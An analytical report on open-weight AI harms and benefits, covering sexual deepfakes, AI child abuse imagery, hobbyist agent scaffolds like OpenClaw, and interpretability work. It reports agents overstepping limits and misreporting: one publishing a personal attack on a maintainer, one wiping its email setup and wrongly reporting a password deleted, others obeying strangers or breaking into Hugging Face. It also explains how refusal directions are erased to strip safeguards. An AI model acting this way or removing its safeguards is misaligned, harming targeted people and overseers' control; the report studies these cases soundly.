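Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected everything posted to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people ask for sexual deepfakes and others make them. They used software to pick out the explicit images, and then to find which of those AI had generated or altered. For video, they checked a random sample of 200 clips. More than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 clips. With 15,902 images, the total was 24,105 items.

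Of these, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. The paper contrasts this with 4.7% in earlier studies and concludes that deepfakes have spread from public figures to people the users know. The comparison is weak because the abstract gives no source for the 4.7%, and the older marketplace that the paper discusses allowed only celebrities as targets. A forum that accepts photographs of anyone will contain more ordinary people. To show a change over time, researchers would need to measure the same site twice, or two sites with similar rules.

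The 55.8% figure is more reliable, though still approximate. The paper defined celebrities broadly, including anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Its classifier was right on 88 of 100 hand-labelled images. If it was wrong about 12% of all items and every mistake went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. The figure also counts files, although the paper calls it a share of targets. The ten most targeted celebrities account for 15.7% of the celebrity items, while most ordinary people appear in only a few items each, so ordinary people probably make up a larger share of the victims than of the files.

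Demand was even more personal, with ordinary people the subject of three quarters of the 16,876 requests on the board. The researchers matched 22.6% of all requests to a response by comparing faces, but they think the true proportion answered is higher because the method fails when a face is unclear.

Just 61 users who posted under a name made 20.7% of the items, and the most prolific of them made 780. Some seemed to want recognition, while others used free examples to advertise paid commissions. Seventeen also gave technical advice. More than 90% of posts on the board were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell how concentrated the rest of the production was.

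### Editors that need no add-on

Of the sexual likeness add-ons that forum users shared, 98.6% imitated female celebrities, but most of the finished images showed people who weren't famous. One reason is that newer image editors and video generators can work from a single photograph, so a user who wants to target a classmate doesn't need to train an add-on or find someone who has.

In July 2026, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published an audit of such tools, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). It covered Hugging Face's "Spaces", demonstration pages where visitors can run a model in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model read the code of the most popular pages that generate images or video. Only 3% of these pages checked what they produced, and none checked what users submitted. The auditors then gave nine models behind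 prominent image-editing pages one plainly worded request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

For the last part, the auditors set up their own image-editing pages and recorded visitors' requests for one week. Every visitor received an error message instead of an image. The auditors collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages, and a vision-language model classified them. The published percentages are calculated from different totals, so the table also gives them as shares of all requests.

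| Type of request | Published figure | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 5% |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

AI Forensics' summary page lists the 6.7% without its base, so readers could easily take it for a share of all requests.

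Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their pages for sexual use. It could equally be too high. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, which removing duplicates wouldn't catch. People refused by a better-known service may also be more likely to try an unfamiliar page. To protect privacy, the auditors recorded nothing that identified visitors, so they don't know how many people sent the 1,081 requests. They also couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. The audit shows strong demand for undressing on these pages, but it doesn't establish what most people do with image editors.

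### Child sexual abuse imagery

The best regular figures on AI-generated child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to search for and assess such material. According to *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts placed 65% of those 2025 videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos that weren't made with AI.

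The overall increase was much smaller. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts it at 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024. Almost none of those were videos, so the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third in 2025. But in October, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025.

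Such swings don't necessarily reflect changes in the number of offenders or victims. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that one creator may make a large set of images of the same child, so finding a single big collection can change the total considerably. The count may also be too low, because analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata (information stored in the file) indicates this, and the most convincing fakes may pass for photographs.

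AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193. Those 491 reports are under 0.2% of the 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material listed in the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. The share is larger for video, where the 3,443 AI videos equal about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos listed in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

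These percentages are a poor measure of the harm to each victim. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum. Some imitated identified victims of past abuse, child actors or young athletes, and others produced particular kinds of abuse image. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained freely available add-ons on pictures of her childhood abuse, and strangers can use these add-ons to keep producing new abuse images of her years after the original abuse ended.

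Synthetic imagery harms real victims when the model was trained on images of them, as Olivia's case shows, although some offenders claim it is harmless because no child took part. The IWF argues that images of wholly invented children reinforce sexual interest in children and make contact offences more likely. It cites a survey of 5,171 people in which 44% said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with a child. The survey relied on self-reports and covered abuse material in general, so it can't establish how much AI imagery adds to the danger. Police also have to spend time working out whether the child in a realistic image exists and needs rescue, which is a more direct harm.

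Open-weight models matter more here than in most areas of misuse. The IWF calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice" because they run on private computers without moderation or records. Members of some dark-web forums warn each other against hosted services for fear of being identified, and some forums ban people who use such services. *Position* (2026), a paper on child safety in AI, says that most AI-generated abuse imagery, and most models optimised for it, derive from open-source models.

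### How much comes from hobbyists

The three main sources of sexual deepfakes are add-ons and fine-tunes made by hobbyists, unmodified general image editors, and commercial "nudify" services that undress a person in an uploaded photograph. These sources overlap, since a commercial service may run an open-weight model with a hobbyist's fine-tune. Showing that an open-weight model made an image is not enough to attribute it to hobbyists.

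| Study | What it counted | What it can assign to hobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Likeness models | Probably most of the models, but no known number of images |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Likeness add-ons | The same, since most of the files overlap |
| 404 Media | Re-uploaded likeness models | Almost all of the re-uploads, but no images |
| Cui and colleagues | Sexual deepfakes on one forum | An unknown part of the 46% or more made with open-weight models |
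| Bouchaud and Semenzin | Requests to image-editing pages | No measurable share |
| IWF | Child abuse images and videos | Custom models on forums, but no measurable share of the images |

The 46% combines two results from the forum study, which used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images (42.7% in the abstract) to one open-weight family and 66.5% of the videos to one open-weight video model. The study excluded partly altered photographs because the detector often misclassifies them as real. The attributed items come to about 5,700 images and 5,500 videos, or 46% of the 24,105 items. Including other open-weight models would raise this figure. Any items made with unmodified models or through a commercial service would lower the share attributable to hobbyists.

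Two details suggest that their share is substantial. The detector attributed 36.4% of celebrity images, but only 18.2% of images of other people, to one model for which hobbyists have made many likeness add-ons. The developer of the leading video model also reports removing sexual material from its training data, so many of the explicit videos probably relied on someone's later fine-tune, even if nobody had trained an add-on for the person shown.

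The Hugging Face audit doesn't support a similar estimate because it doesn't separate models that hobbyists modified from models that remain as their developers released them. If an unmodified image-editing model undresses people on request, its developer is responsible for that ability, and removing every hobbyist add-on would not remove it.

Closed and commercial products also cause a great deal of this harm. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 270,000 a day, against fewer than 600 a day on the 4chan board. The figures are not a fair comparison of closed models with hobbyists, because "sexualised" is a broader category than explicit and the board is only one of many places where people share deepfakes, but they do show how much one widely used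 product can add. People with no technical skill can use nudify services, some of which charge as little as six cents an image. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the pictures.

The marginal risk of a likeness add-on therefore depends on the target and the user. The add-on adds little risk when a teenager has a classmate's photograph, because a nudify service is an easy substitute. It adds more when someone wants many consistent images of the same celebrity, and probably most when offenders avoid hosted services for fear of being traced.

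Image metadata could provide better estimates, because it sometimes records which model and add-ons produced a picture. Wagner and Cetinic collected this information for images on Civitai, but the site bans sexual images of real people, which would have kept most such images out of public view. A seized computer may hold better evidence. Even if the offender has deleted the metadata, a likeness file named after the person in the images and stored alongside them would strongly suggest how they were made.

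## Agent programs built on open-weight models

Normally a person has to act on a language model's text before it affects anybody else. An agent scaffold can carry out the model's commands, such as sending an email or deleting a file, without anyone approving them. A safety test of the model alone is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do.

### How a scaffold works

Many hobbyists run OpenClaw, a free program that turns a model into a personal assistant. OpenClaw's central component, the gateway, runs on the user's computer and connects to services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). When a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, relevant instructions and a list of permitted tools, and passes them to the model.

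If the user wants to move a dentist's appointment, the model might first output a command to read the calendar. The scaffold reads it, adds the entries to the text and calls the model again. The model then outputs an email proposing Thursday, and the scaffold sends it. The loop continues until the model outputs a reply to the user instead of another command. The scaffold would also carry out a command to delete the calendar, unless someone had restricted that tool.

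OpenClaw stores the agent's personality, standing instructions and memory in ordinary text files, and adds the main ones to the model's input on every turn. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, point out that the agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. By default, OpenClaw's gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so the agent can act when nobody has sent it a message. In the paper's tests, however, the scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents usually asked people for instructions even when told to work alone.

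Small differences in accuracy between models matter more when a task takes many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰). At 97% per step, it completes 54%. A modification that slightly reduces a model's accuracy could therefore make an agent fail much more often, although real agents sometimes correct their mistakes.

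Refusals add up over a multi-step task. If a model has a 10% chance of refusing each step of a harmful task, it would get through 20 steps without a refusal only 12% of the time, so removing its refusals could matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. But this assumes that the individual steps look harmful. Reading a folder or forwarding a message usually looks innocent, so an unmodified model will do it too.

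A scaffold also makes models interchangeable. OpenClaw's *Concepts and configuration* describes a primary model and a list of fallbacks that the program tries in order, so a task could begin on one model and finish on another with different safeguards. The blog post rogs.me's *how i configured openclaws multi model setup so you dont have to* (2026) describes replacing the closed Claude Opus 4.6 with the open-weight GLM-5 after what its author calls Anthropic's "third-party ban". (The author's agent wrote most of the post.)

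OpenRouter's usage page for OpenClaw lists 504 models that people have used with the program through that hosting service. Eight of the ten most used in a recent month came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Nvidia, which all publish weights for many of their models. The only OpenAI model in the top ten processed about 1.5% of the ten models' text. These figures probably overstate the share of open-weight models among hosted ones, since people can buy access to closed models directly from their developers. They also leave out models run on home computers.

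### What people build on stripped models

10a Labs also looked for software that uses stripped models. It collected 44,705 candidate projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept 1,643 applications that used a stripped model, recommended one or set one as the default. General chatbots made up 37%, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The total isn't a count of agents, because a chatbot may not have any tools.

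Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before Weidmann's automated tool appeared, so that tool can't have started it. 10a Labs thinks the number rose because stripped models had become easier to install. That is plausible, but *Uncensored Open-weight Models* doesn't compare the increase with the growth of AI applications in general, which coding assistants have made much easier to write.

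10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. It reports no harmless category, so a program for summarising private letters would presumably count as ambiguous if it used a stripped model.

The malicious category is broad too. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include erotic fiction. The survey found 257 security tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all 266 were classed as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 programs in that category must have been something else, such as chatbots or role-play programs.

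A language model again sorted the applications, and nobody checked the results by hand. If it flagged 90% of the malicious applications and 10% of the others, it would have flagged 411 applications with only about 308, or 19%, being malicious (0.9 × 308 + 0.1 × 1,335 ≈ 411). The true error rates are unknown, so "about a quarter" is a rough estimate even on 10a Labs' own definition.

An application's stated purpose doesn't show that anyone used it, either. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each. One malware generator had 25. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 200,000 by late February 2026. Stars are a poor measure of criminal use, since a fraudster has little reason to bookmark a tool in public, but the low counts suggest that most of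 the applications had few users.

10a Labs found that the developers of the security tools and malware generators started with models that other people had already stripped of safeguards. They added the malicious functions through written instructions, connected tools and the interface, without changing the models further.

### Incidents involving hobbyist agents

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, launched OpenClaw in late 2025 as Clawdbot and settled on its present name in January 2026. OpenAI hired him the following month (Geerling, 2026, *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*). By then, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun had published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's estimate that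 matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month.

The agent had submitted a small change to the code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, explains that the project requires a human to take responsibility for new code and that he had set this task aside for beginners. He closed the request. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name, and later published an apology. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post instead of his account or the original discussion.

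GitHub records on The Shamblog show that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described sending the agent short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me".

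It isn't known which model wrote the post. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and didn't name the models. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked through their websites. That doesn't show that the model was open-weight, because a model may respond differently inside a scaffold with a long personality file. There is also no evidence that anyone had removed the model's refusals. The case is often useful in arguments about hobbyist agents, but it can't count as a harm from open weights.

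Shapira and colleagues were mostly university researchers, not hobbyists, but they used OpenClaw to run the agents in their experiment. They gave each agent an email account and wide control over its own virtual machine. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

In one test, a researcher sent a fictional password to Ash, a Kimi agent owned by someone else, and asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually offered to reset the whole email account, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash then deleted its local email setup, which cut off its own access to the account, and reported that the password was gone. The owner found that the email was still in the online mailbox.

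An open-weight model was part of that failure, though nobody had removed its safeguards. But the Claude agents also carried out many commands for people who had no authority over them. When a researcher asked both agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied, although they ran on the same model. The researchers looked for examples of failure and didn't measure how often agents failed, so the experiment can't show whether Kimi or Claude was safer.

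*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an older case involving a homemade scaffold, which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described in 2024. The agent had remote access to his computer and made changes he hadn't asked for, which left the machine unusable. Shlegeris had built the agent on Claude, a closed model, so the case did not involve open weights.

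### Dividing responsibility

An assessor can ask what the model, the scaffold, the permissions and the operator each contributed to an incident. The test for each factor is whether a realistic change to it alone would have prevented the harm. The table applies this test to the attack on Shambaugh.

| Part | Evidence | Change that would probably have prevented the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several models, none named | A model that refused to write a personal attack |
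| Scaffold | Default text encouraging a humanlike persona; instructions the agent could rewrite | A default setting that held public posts for approval |
| Permissions | Free use of a blog and a GitHub account | An account that could submit code but not publish posts |
| Operator | Little supervision; told the agent to respond without asking | Reading the post before publication |

Any one of these changes might have been enough, so the contributions can't sensibly add up to 100%. It is more useful to ask who could easily have made a change and had reason to see the need for it, and the operator is the clearest answer. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data, but it could still publish anything about other people.

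The Shamblog gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These estimates come from one person, the target of the attack. The operator bears responsibility in each case, but the scaffold's contribution varies. The personality file contained lines such as "Don't stand down", and the operator claimed not to know when that line appeared. If the agent added it, the feature that lets agents rewrite their own instructions contributed much more than if the operator wrote it.

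Better records would make it easier to judge the model's share. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Here, the assessor would most need the name of the model behind each output, every version of the personality file and all the operator's messages. With those, the assessor could give the same input to several models many times and see how often each produced an attack. One run per model would prove little, given how differently the two Claude agents behaved. Published weights help with this testing because the assessor can keep an unchanged copy of the model, whereas a hosted model can be changed or withdrawn.

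Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues are more pessimistic in *No One to Blame* (2026). They applied 20 questions about accountability to OpenClaw and found obstacles on 17. For example, the software's licence disclaims liability, and the chain of people involved includes its developers, model providers, plugin authors and the operator. These problems are serious, but the score makes the case look more unusual than it is. Some of the questions are about legal personhood or a capacity to learn from consequences, and today's AI systems would fail those no matter who ran them. The operator's anonymity is the more important finding, because the operator was able to come forward and explain the agent's behaviour without facing any consequences.

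Open weights could make the most difference when investigators try to identify an agent's operator. A hosting company's records may lead to the operator, though splitting the work between providers makes them harder to piece together. If the operator runs the model at home, investigators have to rely on the sites where the agent posted.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, discuss a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. They conclude that further investment in controlling what agents can do is likely to achieve more than further investment in the models' values. Although no hobbyist was involved, the same reasoning seems even stronger for hobbyists, who can restrict an account in minutes but can't easily make a model reliable. The reasoning fails when the operator wants the harm,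 because they will grant whatever permissions the agent needs.

### Defensive and research uses

Most of the jobs hobbyists describe are mundane. The rogs.me agent manages a calendar and helps with research. *The Engine Room* describes a small OpenClaw setup that uses a Qwen model on a laptop for routine system maintenance, because it costs nothing per request, and a hosted model for other work. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw 🦀* recommends running models locally for privacy. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, but local models do offer a privacy advantage to anyone whose agent reads their email. A badly configured agent can still expose that email even when the model runs locally, as happened when the Kimi agents disclosed messages to strangers.

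Some of the 257 security tools in the 10a Labs survey may be for defensive testing, but the survey doesn't say how many.

The research value is easier to demonstrate. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* examined OpenClaw's security partly because companies often copy or adapt open projects when they build proprietary agents, so the two may share flaws. Shapira and colleagues recorded both failures and successful safeguards. One Kimi agent refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email, and later refused repeated requests to alter stored messages. A test that asked the model only the direct question would have missed the leak.

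## What hobbyists and small teams have added to interpretability and red-teaming

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that someone can fix the fault. Defenders of open weights often cite amateurs' discoveries in these fields as a benefit to weigh against misuse. Some of these discoveries are important, but trained researchers made several of the best-known ones, and some of the hobbyists' best work has been in other areas, such as getting models to handle longer texts.

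### A test for credit

Before crediting a result to hobbyists and open weights, an assessor can ask whether the work required access to the weights, whether amateurs or a small team did it, and whether someone else would soon have done it anyway.

Researchers need a model's weights to read or alter its internal activity, or to train it in a way that no company sells as a service, but they can test prompts through an ordinary chat window. Even a discovery that depended on open weights may not have needed the thousands of stripped models published on Hugging Face, because a researcher can alter a model at home and publish only the measurements.

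Hobbyists can be hard to tell from institutional researchers, but a useful test is whether the person had expert supervision and was paid for their time. A government that restricted open weights could still give researchers with that support access in other ways, but it would be much harder to do this for an anonymous blogger.

The best evidence of what would have happened without a particular person is a duplicate of their result. If another group independently published the same result a week later, the earlier group brought it forward by about a week. The absence of a duplicate is weaker evidence that someone was indispensable, because others have much less reason to look for a result once it is published.

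### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a request, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the list has 4,096 numbers for each word or word fragment. One can treat the list as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is another arrow in the same space, with a length of 1, and the amount of activity along it is:

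amount = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + h₃r₃ + …

where the h's are the numbers in the activity and the r's are those in the direction. Suppose that there are only two dimensions and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Activity of (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while activity of (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Both arrows are 5 units long, but (3, 4) lies entirely along the direction and (4, −3) doesn't lie along it at all. Researchers had already found directions that track such things as the tone of a text.

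Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal works in much the same way. In each of 13 chat models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and the Chinese company 01.AI, with up to 72 billion weights, refusal depended on a single direction. Erasing only the activity along that direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones.

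Erasing the direction stopped the refusals, and adding it was enough to produce them. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. If activity along it merely rose whenever the model refused, erasing it would have made no difference.

Researchers already knew that a little fine-tuning could remove refusals, and the finding helped to explain why. Safety training had apparently added something like a switch and left the dangerous knowledge in place, since erasing one dimension out of thousands couldn't have restored deleted knowledge. After the erasure, the models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and maths, but did worse on a test of whether they repeat popular falsehoods.

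An edited model's behavior still depended on its standing instructions. In one test, an edited Llama 2 model complied with about 80% of harmful requests without Meta's safety instructions and about 23% with them. Arditi and colleagues couldn't say whether the direction represented refusal, danger, or something with no everyday name.

A small team did the research, which required access to model weights, but the team's members were hardly amateurs. Arditi listed himself as independent, while his six co-authors included people at ETH Zürich, the University of Maryland, MIT and Anthropic. The project grew out of SPAR and MATS, two programmes that pair newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS lists Arditi and his co-author Aaquib Syed as alumni on its page for the paper. The team presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference.

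Someone else would probably have found the same result within a year or so. In October 2023, Zou and colleagues used a direction to make a model refuse more often, and their published code included an example of the reverse for a single request. Nina Rimsky, one of Arditi's co-authors, had earlier tried a related method that weakened refusals but made the answers too incoherent to be useful. Arditi's team found a method that worked across 13 models and kept the answers readable, which made the result much harder to dismiss.

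Hobbyists' main contribution was to turn the finding by Arditi's team into abliteration, a method for removing a model's refusals. The team had argued that publishing the finding created no new risk because people could already fine-tune refusals away. That was true for determined people, but many others turned out to want an easier method. In November 2026, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn" about the use of abliterated models.

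The paper gave researchers a simple, checkable fact about how models refuse, and more than 400 later papers cite it. It also gave thousands of people an easy way to remove refusals. If others would soon have found the same thing, that is a reason to discount both its scientific value and its contribution to misuse. Models with their refusals removed would have existed without it, since in mid-2025 those made by fine-tuning or other training outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one in Lin and colleagues' count.

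### What later work changed

Later researchers have kept the basic finding but found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found, in all of them, cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of directions made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. If the basic directions are a and b, the cone contains 2a + b and 0.1a + 3b, but not a − b. On this account, the direction that Arditi's team found in each model was one of infinitely many that would have worked.

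*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal. The model refused some requests on safety grounds, and others because it lacked the ability to do the task or the request was too vague. Each kind of refusal had its own direction. The similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The 11 directions therefore have a lot in common, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0.

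This overlap helps explain why the 11 directions had similar effects. Pushing a model along any of them made it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, with a similar trade-off each time. The paper attributes this to a shared core, with additional parts for each category that shape how the model refuses. Erasing a direction left other refusal components in place, so an abliterated model may still refuse some kinds of request. This is another reason to test it on more than one subject.

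Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found one direction that represents whether a request is harmful and a separate one for refusing it. A trick that prevents the refusal can leave the harm signal intact. A hosting company could in principle monitor that signal and block the answer, but this wouldn't help with a copy on somebody's own computer.

Other researchers use the refusal direction as a measuring tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures how closely the activity in two 8-billion-weight models aligns with that direction on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. As its title indicates, requiring a model to answer with a letter suppresses refusal, so an assessor who relied on multiple-choice questions could underestimate how often the model refuses in ordinary conversation. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining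 under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 systems and 100 prompts to examine which kinds of safety training survive the removal of refusals.

People who strip refusals from models often describe the removal as precise. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine", and added, "That's it." Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested that idea on a task unrelated to harm. Each week for 18 weeks, the original and abliterated versions of several models predicted whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, making 21,600 predictions in total. No model refused, so Fafuła attributed the differences between the original and abliterated versions to side effects of the editing, and concluded that the removal "is not clean".

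All the edited models came from one maker. This made the comparison more consistent, but the side effects might partly be due to that maker's technique. Share prices also tend to move together, so the 21,600 predictions provide less information than the same number of independent predictions would.

The forum post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* investigates whether poor technique caused the quality loss in an abliterated Qwen model with 27 billion weights, which people had downloaded more than 200,000 times. Unlike Arditi's experiment, this kind of work depends on modified models that hobbyists have published, and its main value is showing what is wrong with them.

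### Discoveries that began outside the big laboratories

The logit lens is the clearest amateur contribution to interpretability. In August 2020, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist posted this method for seeing what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. GPT-2's last step converts the final layer's activity into a score for every possible next word, and the logit lens applies the same step to the activity in earlier layers. Sensible guesses often appeared about halfway through the layers, and later layers refined them.

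Researchers still use the logit lens for a quick look inside a model, though it works badly on some models. Belrose and colleagues (2023) made it more reliable by training a small correction for each layer. The original work required access to the weights but no changes to them, and it cost very little money. The idea is simple enough that someone else would surely have had it eventually, but perhaps not in 2020, when few people were studying the insides of language models.

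Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported "glitch tokens" in early 2023. A token is an entry in a model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. While examining how two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, represent their vocabulary, they noticed some odd tokens, including the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. When they asked the closed model GPT-3 to repeat these tokens, it often produced an unrelated word, an evasion or an insult. This probably happened because the tokens were common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but rare in the training text, so the model learned almost nothing about them.

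Rumbelow and Watkins found the strange entries by examining the weights. The fault then turned up in closed models that used the same vocabulary, so OpenAI benefited from research on open ones. But this work also came out of MATS. In 2024, Land and Bartolo of the AI company Cohere published an automatic method for finding such tokens and found them in many other models. Their work built on the earlier discovery, so it isn't an independent replication.

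The ideas behind control vectors mostly moved from researchers to hobbyists. A control vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its writing gloomier. Academic and independent researchers published the main methods in 2023. In early 2024, the programmer Theia Vogel released software that made the vectors quickly on ordinary hardware, and programs for running models at home soon supported them. Hobbyists contributed by making an existing method easier to use.

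Making a method easier to use doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a project that a GitHub user built in September 2026, which let visitors interact with small open models steered towards pain-related language. The project borrowed from *The Pain Axis*, an interpretability paper that does not claim models consciously feel pain. Cameron Berg, one of the paper's authors, condemned the project as "gratuitously cruel". The project drew a lot of attention to the paper, much of it based on a misunderstanding, but added no finding of its own.

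Hobbyists have a stronger claim to the methods that let models process longer texts. Many models mark a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with the position. A model trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens was never trained on the angles for position 8,000, and its output usually becomes incoherent there. In June 2023, a pseudonymous hobbyist reported that one could divide every position by four, so that position 8,000 gets the angles of position 2,000. Meta's researchers published the same idea within days and acknowledged the hobbyist's post. This is unusually good evidence that the idea would have appeared only a few days later without the hobbyist.

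Dividing by four also put neighbouring words only a quarter of a step apart, which made them harder to distinguish. Bowen Peng posted a solution on Reddit the same month. It compressed the slow rotations, which help the model track long distances, and left the fastest ones almost unchanged. Peng and three collaborators developed this into YaRN and published it as a paper later that year. DeepSeek used YaRN in V3, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss. No equally close duplicate appeared at the time, so hobbyists deserve more credit for this step than for the original idea. But the method made models more capable and had little to do with interpretability or safety.

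University and company researchers developed most of the formulas for merging models, including task vectors. Hobbyists contributed the more unusual experiments, such as stacking layers from different models, and a great deal of trial and error. Charles Goddard started the merging toolkit MergeKit as his own project before he joined Arcee. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI used an automated search to choose merging recipes, which hobbyists had largely been choosing by intuition. Many hobbyists were competing on public leaderboards, where someone who tries hundreds of merges can easily end up with one that does well on the test but isn't much better at anything else.

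Small models built to study emergent misalignment are the most useful recent example for safety research. Betley and colleagues had found that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which they could fine-tune through OpenAI's service but couldn't examine internally. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in open-weight models, the smallest with only half a billion weights, and published the results for others to study.

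OpenAI published its own study of what happens inside GPT-4o that same month, so researchers would have had some explanation even without open weights. But outsiders could repeat Turner and Soligo's experiments, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's. Turner and Soligo also worked through MATS, so this is another case that shows the value of open weights more than the contribution of amateurs.

### Red-teaming by the public

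In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. It ran the contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and invited entrants to look for problems such as deception, sabotage and cheating on tasks. Entrants could have found many of these flaws through a hosted copy, but having the weights let them run the model as often as their hardware allowed and submit results that anyone could check against the same file.

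OpenAI might eventually have found the same flaws itself, but it would hardly have offered half a million dollars if it had expected to find them all. Hobbyists' share of the credit is harder to judge, because prizes of that size also attract professionals working in their spare time. Contest results don't show how much the entrants missed.

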